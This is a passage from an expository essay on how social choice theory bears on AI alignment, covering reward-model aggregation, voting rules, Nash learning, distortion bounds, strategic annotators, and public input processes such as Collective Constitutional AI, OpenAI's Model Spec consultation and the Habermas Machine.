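Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. If all the annotators agreed, the model's weights could keep growing until it got every pair right. But when annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward badly mispredicts one side, whichever answer it favors. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, and the model uses them to fit comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers.

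Unanimity is a minimal requirement for any way of combining opinions. Thousands of annotators rarely all agree on a pair of answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy point to a setting where the requirement matters in practice. Some developers have answers compared under a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, all of them will often agree, and a method that violates unanimity can give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

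Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that the method will then find a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if some set of weights produces one. But they also prove that when rewards are weighted sums, no method that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can guarantee unanimity. The ordinary Copeland rule always respects unanimity, but sometimes no set of weights can produce its ranking.

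Ge's team propose a fix that builds a ranking from the top down. First place goes to the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those that some set of weights could put first without overruling a unanimous preference. Second place is filled in the same way, and so on. This satisfies both properties, but it assumes that each annotator's ranking follows from some weighted sum of the same features. The team present it as a theoretical result rather than a replacement for current training.

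The problem came from tying the rewards together, but a more flexible reward model does not always solve it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on the size of its weights. They conjecture that the same holds for larger networks, including the transformers that developers use.

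They have more success changing the data. Each comparison can be pictured as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, then a weighted sum fitted in the usual way respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers that nobody has compared. This guarantee can fail if the lengths differ. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly. Real data will only approximate this ideal, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

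Even with ideal data, the fitted rewards may go against a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that this is a fault. If two groups want different things, strict majority consistency gives the larger group everything, so the result reverses when a group's share falls from 51 to 49 per cent. A developer may prefer a result that shifts gradually with the groups' sizes.

Nasipuri and colleagues use the data as collected and change what training minimises. Their method lets each answer's reward differ from the weighted sum, keeps the differences small, and requires the adjusted rewards to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. These adjustments exist only for answers already in the data, so the method also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it gets wrong by itself.

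They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. In each vote they used, five people had ranked four statements. A weighted sum fitted with the Bradley–Terry method reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences, and 22.7 per cent of those held by a majority but not by everyone. The new method reduced these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the researchers counted errors on the same preferences they had used for fitting, and having 768 features for 2,000 statements made a close fit easy. The results still show that the standard method reverses some unanimous preferences in real votes, and that in this case a weighted sum could have preserved most of them.

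## Choosing a voting rule for language models deliberately

Chatbot developers often apply a voting rule without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) finds the same thing across machine learning, from auctions to search rankings, where many systems combine people's preferences, often without anyone examining the values built into the method. Conitzer and colleagues argue that if training on conflicting feedback combines it anyway, developers should choose the rule openly. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, make fewer factual mistakes and win wider acceptance, but their position paper doesn't test these benefits. The food charity's 23 volunteers are weak evidence about acceptance.

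### Voters, ballots and answers

AI companies have mostly recruited annotators through online labour platforms. Conitzer's team would instead start with everyone the system affects and choose a smaller group to represent them. A developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. The developer could also let each person delegate their vote to someone they trust, who could delegate it again.

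The ballot should be natural to fill in, informative about people's values and usable in training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about their values. Free-text comments are natural and informative but harder to train on. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose their own format and having a language model turn their comments into ratings, although somebody would then have to check how the model interprets the ballots.

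The alternatives in a vote could also be sets of three replies, which the chatbot would present as a list, or sets of probabilities, which would determine how often the chatbot gives each reply.

The simplest proposal is to replace the single annotator who ranks the answers to a prompt with a jury. The developer merges the jury's rankings using a voting rule of her choice, then trains the reward model on the result. This multiplies the cost of each prompt by the size of the jury. Another proposal is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and combine the predictions for a simulated population that resembles the real one. A chatbot could hold such a vote whenever a user asks something, by drafting many answers and returning the winner. But nobody can inspect and replace a simulated voter assembled from traits such as age, country and level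 of education, as the Pittsburgh voters could with the models that voted on their behalf.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against applying results about elections to chatbots unchanged. An election picks a winner from a short list that every voter has ranked, while RLHF produces a scoring function that must also cover answers nobody has judged. They divide the task into extending people's judgements to new answers and combining the judgements of people who disagree, and found that researchers had worked almost entirely on the first part. Both parts matter, because a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when the rule for combining a jury's rankings is excellent.

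### Drawing the answer by lot

Suppose 100 users vote on the painkiller question again, and this time their ballots form a cycle:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | B (caution and referral) | C (refusal) | A (full answer) |
| 20 | A | C | B |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 15 | A | B | C |

A beats B by 55 votes to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each wins once, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. The Borda count ties B and C at 105 points, with A at 90.

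A maximal lottery settles such cases by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities that no rival beats on average. The rival can be a single answer or another lottery. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery loses by 10 whenever it draws B and wins by 30 whenever it draws C. Its average margins against the three answers are:

- against A: 30r − 10q
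- against B: 10p − 20r
- against C: 20q − 30p

None of these may be negative, which is possible here only if all three are zero. Then q = 3r and p = 2r, and since the probabilities add up to one, A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets a lower probability than you might expect from its Borda score because its big win is over A, and a lottery that drew C more often would lose to B.

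Maximal lotteries always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the other answers' chances, which matters when a language model keeps rephrasing itself. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. Maximal lotteries are also the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to rules that produce lotteries.

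Conitzer and colleagues see a case for randomness on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out something that one side considers important. Randomness is less attractive for the painkiller question. One user in six would get a refusal and one in three would get overdose figures, purely by chance. Anyone who wants the figures could also keep asking, with an 87 per cent chance of getting them within five attempts.

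### Training a chatbot towards a lottery

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training method that leads to such a lottery. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle, which is impossible with one score per answer. The language model then plays a game in which it and an opponent answer the same prompt and the preference model compares their answers. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, here a way of answering that no opponent beats more than half the time. In practice, the opponent is a blend of the current model with its original or earlier versions.

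They illustrate the difference from RLHF with three groups of people and three answers, X, Y and Z. The first group prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y, and each chooses at random between the other pairs. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, X gets the highest reward, so a chatbot that maximises reward always gives X. If the first group grows to 36 per cent and the others shrink to 32 each, it always gives Y. A chatbot trained with Nash learning changes only slightly, from giving X, Y and Z 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time to giving them 32, 32 and 36 per cent of the time.

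Munos and colleagues think this better reflects people's diversity. In this example it does, but only because the preferences form a cycle. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to all others and 49 per cent prefer another, the maximal lottery always picks the first answer. A developer who wants the minority's view to appear in proportion to its support needs a different rule.

The experiments so far mainly show that the training works. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare their summaries with an RLHF model's. With only one AI judge, this couldn't show how the method treats people who disagree. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random. They then tested disagreement directly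 by asking a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favourite colour and training it on 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. Two fifths of this population ranked red first, then green, then blue. The rest ranked blue first, then red, then green.

After RLHF, the model nearly always answered red, the Borda winner. After training by a method from the Nash family, it nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the Nash model still answered blue. When preferences among the three colours formed a cycle, the Nash model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

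Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red as a failure, but two fifths of the population put blue last and nobody put red last, so Borda's supporters could call red a success. The experiment confirms that real training can follow the theory when there are only three possible answers, each a single word. It provides little evidence about prompts with endless possible answers, few of which anyone has compared.

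### How much welfare a rule can lose

Another argument for Nash learning doesn't depend on siding with Condorcet. Suppose a developer wants the answer that people value most on average, but sees only their comparisons between answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far short she could fall. They define a method's distortion as the average value of the best answer divided by the average value of what the method delivers, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that users could get only a fifth of the value they might have had.

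In their model, each person assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). η measures how closely people's choices follow these values. When η is high, people nearly always choose the answer they value more, even if the difference is small, while at low η they choose inconsistently even when the difference is large.

With unlimited data and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the worst case for Nash learning is about η/2. For standard reward learning, which picks the Borda winner, it is at least about η when η is large, and at most roughly η²/4. The exact formulas give:

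| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent voters make things worse because a voter who picks her favourite every time reveals only which answer she prefers. When people waver, the split of their choices also shows roughly how much they care.

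An example with η = 10 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose users ask how to take a common medicine, and one user in 21 also takes a second drug that makes it dangerous. Only one answer warns about this. That user values the warning at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 20 find the warning slightly tiresome, and value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. They choose the warning over another answer 47.5 per cent of the time, so on average it gets 9.5 votes from them and one from her, which is half of the 21. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly on average. People value the warning five times as much on average as any other answer, but if each person makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

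So about 5 is the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in this case, and Nash learning achieves it. Its output wins at least half the time against every rival, including the best answer, so its value must be at least about a fifth of the best answer's. The Borda winner has no such guarantee, because it needs only a high average win rate against all the answers in the data and may lose badly to the best one.

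The gap can become enormous when training has to keep the chatbot close to the original model. Suppose users want a dinner recipe, and η is again 10. Nearly everyone values a curry at 1, a soup at 0.1 and a tripe stew at 0, but one person in 2,000 values the stew at 1 and the other two at 0. The original model almost never suggests the curry, and training can't change that, so the choice is between the soup and the stew. People choose the soup over the stew 73 per cent of the time. But if 9,999 in every 10,000 comparisons involving the soup or the stew pair it with the curry, the stew gets the higher reward, because the few people who like it choose it over the curry, while hardly anybody chooses the soup over the curry. The chatbot then recommends the stew to everyone, and users get a two-hundredth of the value they would have had from the soup.

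Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, while that of Nash learning stays at about η/2. Their example depends on annotators comparing answers that are very different from those the chatbot gives, and they don't know how bad the worst case is when the two match. A developer who has annotators compare answers sampled from her own model avoids this particular problem.

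The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two unnamed language models. It ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores, so the Borda winner comes first, even though another model could be much more useful to the average user.

Distortion measures the worst case, so it doesn't predict how a voting rule will do with a real population. It also assumes that everyone's values can be measured on the same scale and that people who waver have less at stake, which was doubtful for the Moral Machine's voters too. A developer who doubts these assumptions has less reason to prefer Nash learning on welfare grounds, but she could still ask people better questions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of opinions in a population. In the medicine example, the woman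 who needs the warning would choose it every time. The researchers also report that how long people take to answer carries information about how much they care.

Even a rule that achieves the highest average welfare may leave some people worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tests several rules on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under both standard RLHF and the rule that maximises total welfare, some did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The developer can prevent this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare and maximising the total subject to that guarantee. In the test, this lowered the average, mainly because meeting the minimum for a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

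### Voters who misreport

So far we have assumed that voters report their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from ranked ballots and at least three alternatives can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences.

Drawing lots does not by itself solve the problem. In the cycle above, 20 people rank the answers A, C, B. Suppose five of them claim to prefer B to C. B's lead over C grows from 20 to 30, and the lottery's probabilities of choosing A, B and C change from 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 to 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Their favourite, A, is now more likely to be chosen, and B and C are both less likely.

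Even paid annotators may sometimes have a motive to slant their answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry that some may do so to spread a narrative they favour. If a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, campaigners or a company that wants its products recommended could also take part, under as many accounts as they can open.

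Researchers disagree about how much damage dishonest voting could do. Dai and Fleisig consider it a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a scoring function. They cite work on a simpler learning task in which about 10 per cent of evaluators had to act together to change the outcome much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can ruin the result of one recent method for learning from people with different preferences. The annotator can do this by wildly overstating a preference about something that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. These findings are compatible because the simpler task dilutes each person's influence, while the proof describes a worst case for a method that lets one person's extreme preferences count heavily. A developer who takes more care to represent individuals should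 therefore also limit how far each can move the result.

Conitzer and colleagues give a simple example of such a limit. Two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third person can report 0 and pull the result from 5 to 4, closer to her view. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. Kleine Buening's team extend this idea to reward models by taking the median of each learned weight across annotators, and show that annotators then gain little by lying, under certain assumptions about the data and the possible behaviours. But medians can let a majority win every dispute, a drawback that Feffer and colleagues found in the Moral Machine setting.

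Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without such assumptions, any method that never rewards lying must, in effect, obey one annotator or choose from a fixed pair of answers. With 100 annotators, such a method may deliver only a hundredth of the best possible welfare.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, shows how to avoid this by holding a separate vote on each question the model will face, with two possible answers to each. For every question, the developer fixes a rule that turns the votes into a probability for each answer. An answer's probability must never fall when it gains a vote. The developer might follow the majority, or have the model give an answer that 70 per cent support 70 per cent of the time. Only the side a person takes counts, so exaggerating has no effect.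 If the value people get from different questions adds up, a false vote about a eulogy can't help anybody get her way about painkillers, and can only raise the chance of the eulogy she likes less.

The paper also finds that standard RLHF can be such a system. If annotators are consistent and the training questions match those the model will face, its average effect is the same as asking a randomly chosen annotator about each question. This result concerns a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities its reward model predicts. In the earlier example, supporters of the full painkiller answer gained by lying about the refusal because the chatbot always gave the top-scoring answer of three. A lie about one pair could therefore change which answer won another. Developers who train hard towards the highest reward are closer to the earlier example.

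Separate votes also don't measure how much people care, as with the calorie counts. The paper proves that a rule that follows randomly chosen voters can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a majority with mild views opposes a small group with intense ones. The rule lost only a limited share on real preferences about kidneys, donated food, crash dilemmas and chatbot answers, because none of these populations was divided this way.

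### Letting people have different answers

Perhaps chatbots don't need a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when a group can't agree on a restaurant, its members can split up and eat in different places. Likewise, a country could train a model on its own citizens' feedback, or a developer could collect everyone's feedback and then group people who agree.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A developer can train a reward model for each group and let users pick the one that suits them, show several answers side by side, or personalise a single model. Nobody will answer thousands of questions to train a private chatbot, so personalisation methods describe each user by a few numbers, such as how much weight she puts on each of a handful of shared scoring functions, and estimate those numbers from a few comparisons.

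For many requests this is clearly better than a vote. A user who needs a eulogy for her uncle can have a funny speech or a solemn one without anyone else having to agree, so there is no reason to give everyone the same response that most people rank second.

Other answers affect people besides the user who asked. Many of the participants in Bangalore preferred the chatbot that offered antibiotics for a cold. A personalised model would learn to offer them, but needless antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria that make other people ill. Dai and Fleisig therefore separate preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must apply to all users. They also cite the political theorist David Miller, who thought that the Borda count often works well but that some key moral decisions may call for majority rule. On this view, a developer would sort questions by type and then choose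 a rule for each type, although people will also disagree about how to sort them.

Training separate models for different groups doesn't remove the need for a voting rule either. Even a model trained only on one country's feedback needs a way to handle disagreements within that country. Some systems can't be split by group, such as one that a national government uses for all its citizens. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, or conflict with one another when they pursue different groups' goals.

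Personalisation may also harm the user. A chatbot that learns what a user likes to hear can narrow the information she sees and reinforce what she already believes, and Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalisation. Such limits have to apply even to users who don't want them, so setting them is another collective decision.

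## Voting on written principles instead of single decisions

Developers usually write limits on personalisation as general rules, and people could vote on those rules instead of on individual answers. One rule about overdose figures would cover everyone who asks about a dose, so voters would have far fewer questions to settle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind RLHF. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a published rule also helps people tell whether a chatbot's odd behaviour is a bug or intentional. Someone who proposes a rule can also give reasons for it, which she can't do by clicking on the better of two answers.

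But voting on rules instead of cases can reverse the outcome. If Ann, Ben and Carla had voted separately on whether the war photograph had historical value and whether such value outweighs a child's dignity, they would have kept the picture up. Voting this way gives a user reasons that fit the decision, but most of the moderators disagree with that decision.

People may also agree on a rule only because they interpret it differently. All 100 voters in the painkiller poll could support "avoid harming users", even if some think sharing overdose figures harms users and others think withholding them does.

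### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes each step.

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had drawn many junk responses. The filter improved the data, but it excluded people who don't follow AI and may still be affected by it.

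The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis then looks for groups of people who vote alike. It places the voters on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two. (The paper puts 708 people in one and 386 in the other, 92 more than it says took part.) The organisers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

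score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 88 per cent of all voters support it, but it scores 0.69. Another statement, backed by 74 per cent of the larger group and 99 per cent of the smaller, has less support overall, about 83 per cent, but scores 0.73. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second would get in. No statement could pass with less than 72.3 per cent support in either group, which makes the method much stricter than majority rule, which is what *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes it to be.

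However, the formula protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If 50 people in the smaller group objected to a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.87, even if those 50 were the only people it affected.

Multiplying also gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes, so a vote in the smaller group moves the score more. The rule still meets May's condition of anonymity because the groups depend only on how people vote.

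### From statements to a trained model

The model learned the principles through Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. An AI model compares two answers to a prompt against a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks the one that fits better. These choices replace human comparisons of harmlessness, but human comparisons are still used to train the model to be helpful.

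The training uses different principles for different comparisons, so the principles replace annotators as the voters in the reward model. If two principles favour different answers, fitting the reward model combines the resulting preferences roughly as a Borda count would. Nobody in the project voted on these trade-offs. The organisers acknowledge that they left them to the model and that such choices will need much more human input.

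They had already made many other choices. In moderation, they cut the 1,127 statements to 275, mostly for sensible reasons such as duplication, nonsense or hateful content. They also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but it would be a poor reason to drop the same statement for an AI agent that can send email.

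The organisers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They wanted to change as little as possible about the training, which is a fair engineering reason but is unrelated to how much the public agreed on. They also merged similar statements by hand, since an idea that appeared five times would have influenced more of the comparisons. Then they rewrote the statements as instructions, trying to change the wording as little as possible. They published the data, so others can check their decisions, but the participants never voted on the finished list.

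Some of the principles that passed are very vague. Few people would be likely to vote against "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", for example. A formula that rewards agreement between groups favours statements like this, because people are more likely to object to specific ones. The organisers see the low polarisation in the votes as a sign of common ground, and some of it probably is. But they also say that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

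### What changed in the model

About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). People who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The models differed slightly in how harmful they seemed, equivalent to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. That difference was barely significant, and the paper labels the scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model seemed less harmful.

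The models differed most clearly in social bias. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer, the public's model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models also handled awkward questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

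On a test built from opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The organisers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the vote worked as it should, because people can hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to repeat them. A system that copied their survey answers would miss that preference.

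None of these tests measures whether the model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing lists of principles, observed that researchers had not investigated how well a model trained this way follows each one. OpenAI has since released a set of tests for its rulebook, the Model Spec. Voting on a rule has little value if the model ignores it, so testing whether models follow their rules matters as much as the voting formula.

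### OpenAI's rankings and its rulebook

OpenAI began by offering outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with ways of gathering "democratic inputs to AI". In January 2024, Silicon Republic reported that the company had announced a team that would collect public views on its models' behaviour and put suggestions into practice.

In the team's 2025 study, participants ranked answers rather than rules. To compare their rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model read the Spec and rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the model had learned from data about human preferences and may have read popular views into vague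 rules.

OpenAI then looked for amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the changes that made the ranker agree more often with the participants. If agreement means the share of pairs that the ranker and the participants put in the same order, this search resembles the Kemeny rule, except that it can only find rankings that some wording of the Spec would produce. In the other, a researcher read the responses, proposed changes, and had a model check them against participants' reasons. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent.

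One amendment that OpenAI adopted concerned political content. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive content, provided it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The amendment mostly clarified this rule. The new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) presents alongside the old, allows content for a broad or unspecified audience and makes clear that it may concern a particular politician, party or campaign.

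OpenAI didn't adopt two more substantial proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off to do more research and product work first.

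The refusal on political content shows a weakness of voting on single answers. One leaflet written for one kind of voter does little harm, and a participant who ranks it highly isn't making a mistake. The danger comes from millions of such leaflets, and she can't see that from the one answer she is ranking. If she were voting on the rule, someone could at least make that argument to her before she voted.

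### Voting on criteria

The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. This task falls between ranking answers and writing rules. Hitzig and colleagues ended up with about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to legally avoid hiring them. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the law and to state a moral objection, but also to stay neutral and not scold him.

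The researchers score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. When a participant wrote her own criterion, only she rated it, so if she gave it a 10, it has the same weight as the one rated by 16 people. The researchers chose the formula so that each extra rater would add less weight than the last, and they say other methods may be better.

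They also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. It is easier to use, but they acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views. When people ranked new answers, both versions correctly predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time, and which would place higher in the group's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want, but leave out much of why they disagree.

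### Ruling answers out

A vote might decide which options society should accept at all, rather than which answer or rule is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and leaves the choice among the accepted options to a later stage. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The researchers give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

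Suppose each of the 100 voters in the original painkiller poll rejects only the answer she ranked last:

| Answer | Accept | Reject | Has a majority | Survives minority veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 45 | 55 | No | No |
| B (caution and referral) | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| C (refusal) | 55 | 45 | Yes | No |

The veto adapts an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin, who gave each group the power to block a share of the options in proportion to its size. The 45 people who reject the refusal are 45 per cent of the voters, so they can block it if they all prefer more than 55 per cent (100 minus 45) of the answers to it. They all prefer the other two of the three answers, or 67 per cent, so they block the refusal.

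This version of the veto is easy to defeat by adding near-copies of an answer. If the developer adds a slightly worse refusal to the list, the 45 prefer only two of the four answers, or 50 per cent, to the original refusal, so they can no longer block it.

It can also let through options that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject them can't agree on anything better. In data from nine political elections, the least popular option that survived typically had the approval of only 4 per cent of voters. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger veto, which compares the objectors with the people who accept the option. A group can block an option if

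objectors ÷ people who accept it > 1 − share of options that all the objectors prefer to it

With the extra refusal on the list, the left side is 45/55, or 0.82, and the right side is 0.5, so the group can block the original refusal again. The developer would now need nine versions of the refusal for one to survive the veto. If more people reject an option than accept it, the left side is above 1 and the objectors can always block it, so every option that survives has at least as many supporters as opponents.

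The third reason depends on a further step, head-to-head contests between the surviving answers. If at least one answer is acceptable to everybody, this step removes any answer that somebody rejects.

The researchers tried these rules on 319 prompts from the OpenAI study, in which participants could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, requiring only a majority let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block, and in 52 cases the weaker veto let through an answer that lacked majority support. Combining the stronger veto with the head-to-head contests avoided both problems and typically left only answers that nobody had rejected.

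That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 17 people judged each prompt, and a group that small can find an unobjectionable answer much more easily than a country can. Flagging was also optional, so the data don't distinguish people who accepted every answer from people who didn't bother to flag any. The paper assumes voters are honest, but a group would gain blocking power by calling every answer except its favourite unacceptable. The rules may also exclude every possible answer. A legislature that rejects every proposal can keep the current law, but a chatbot still has to send the woman with the bad back a reply, so somebody must choose a default.

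### The Habermas Machine

A group that rejects every draft could also ask for a better one. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, automates this. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by giving one another reasons under fair conditions.

Each member of a small group writes down her opinion on a political question. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the whole group might support. The members rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one. They then criticise the winner, the model writes new versions, and they rank those.

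The machine uses the Schulze rule, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't, the rule compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. In the cycle that illustrated the Kemeny rule, A beats B directly with 55 votes. But B beats C with 75 and C beats A with 70, which makes a chain from B to A with a strength of 70, so the rule ranks B above A. Its full order is B, C, A, the same as the Kemeny rule's.

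Across several experiments with a total of 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions also tended to move closer together during the process. Tessler's team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

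The questions were about British politics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, so this is indirect evidence about rules for AI. It does suggest a way around the problem of who writes the options, since members can reject a draft and say why. But the model still writes every draft, and one that learns to write statements people endorse may learn to write vague ones. People would endorse "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" here too. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that wrongly believes antibiotics cure colds could agree on a clear, popular statement saying so.

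### Talking first, or just counting

Supporters of deliberation think people should discuss a question before they vote on it, and some think a good discussion makes the vote a formality. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it. She thinks a varied group of ordinary people who deliberate and then vote by majority can make better decisions than a small group of experts, because its members notice different things. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has promoted a lighter form of deliberation using Polis. Users can't reply to one another, which limits trolling, and those who want wide support have to write statements their opponents can accept.

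The case for discussion is strong when people lack information or haven't thought about a question before. In Bangalore, one sentence of explanation shifted preferences towards the correct treatment for a cold. Discussion can also reveal conflicts between principles. Someone who has voted for both "be as helpful as possible" and "never provide information without high confidence" may not notice the conflict until another participant asks what the chatbot should tell a patient whose doctors disagree. Collective Constitutional AI suggests both discussion and examples of model behaviour for future rounds.

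Simple votes have some advantages over discussion. They cost less to run, so far more people can take part, and someone who is shy or speaks the language badly has as much say as a skilled speaker. Anybody with the ballots can repeat the count, whereas it is much harder to check whether a facilitator or a language model summarised a discussion fairly. Discussion can also spread errors if people give in to a confident speaker.

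Landemore's proposal still ends in a vote, so the disagreement is mainly about what should come before it. Discussion seems most useful while people are drafting a rule and working out what it would do in practice. Once the rule is written, a large and simple vote is a good test of whether people who didn't help draft it accept it. Neither Anthropic's project nor OpenAI's included a second vote on the finished text. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, because its proposals may not match what the participants meant.

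### Who has the last word

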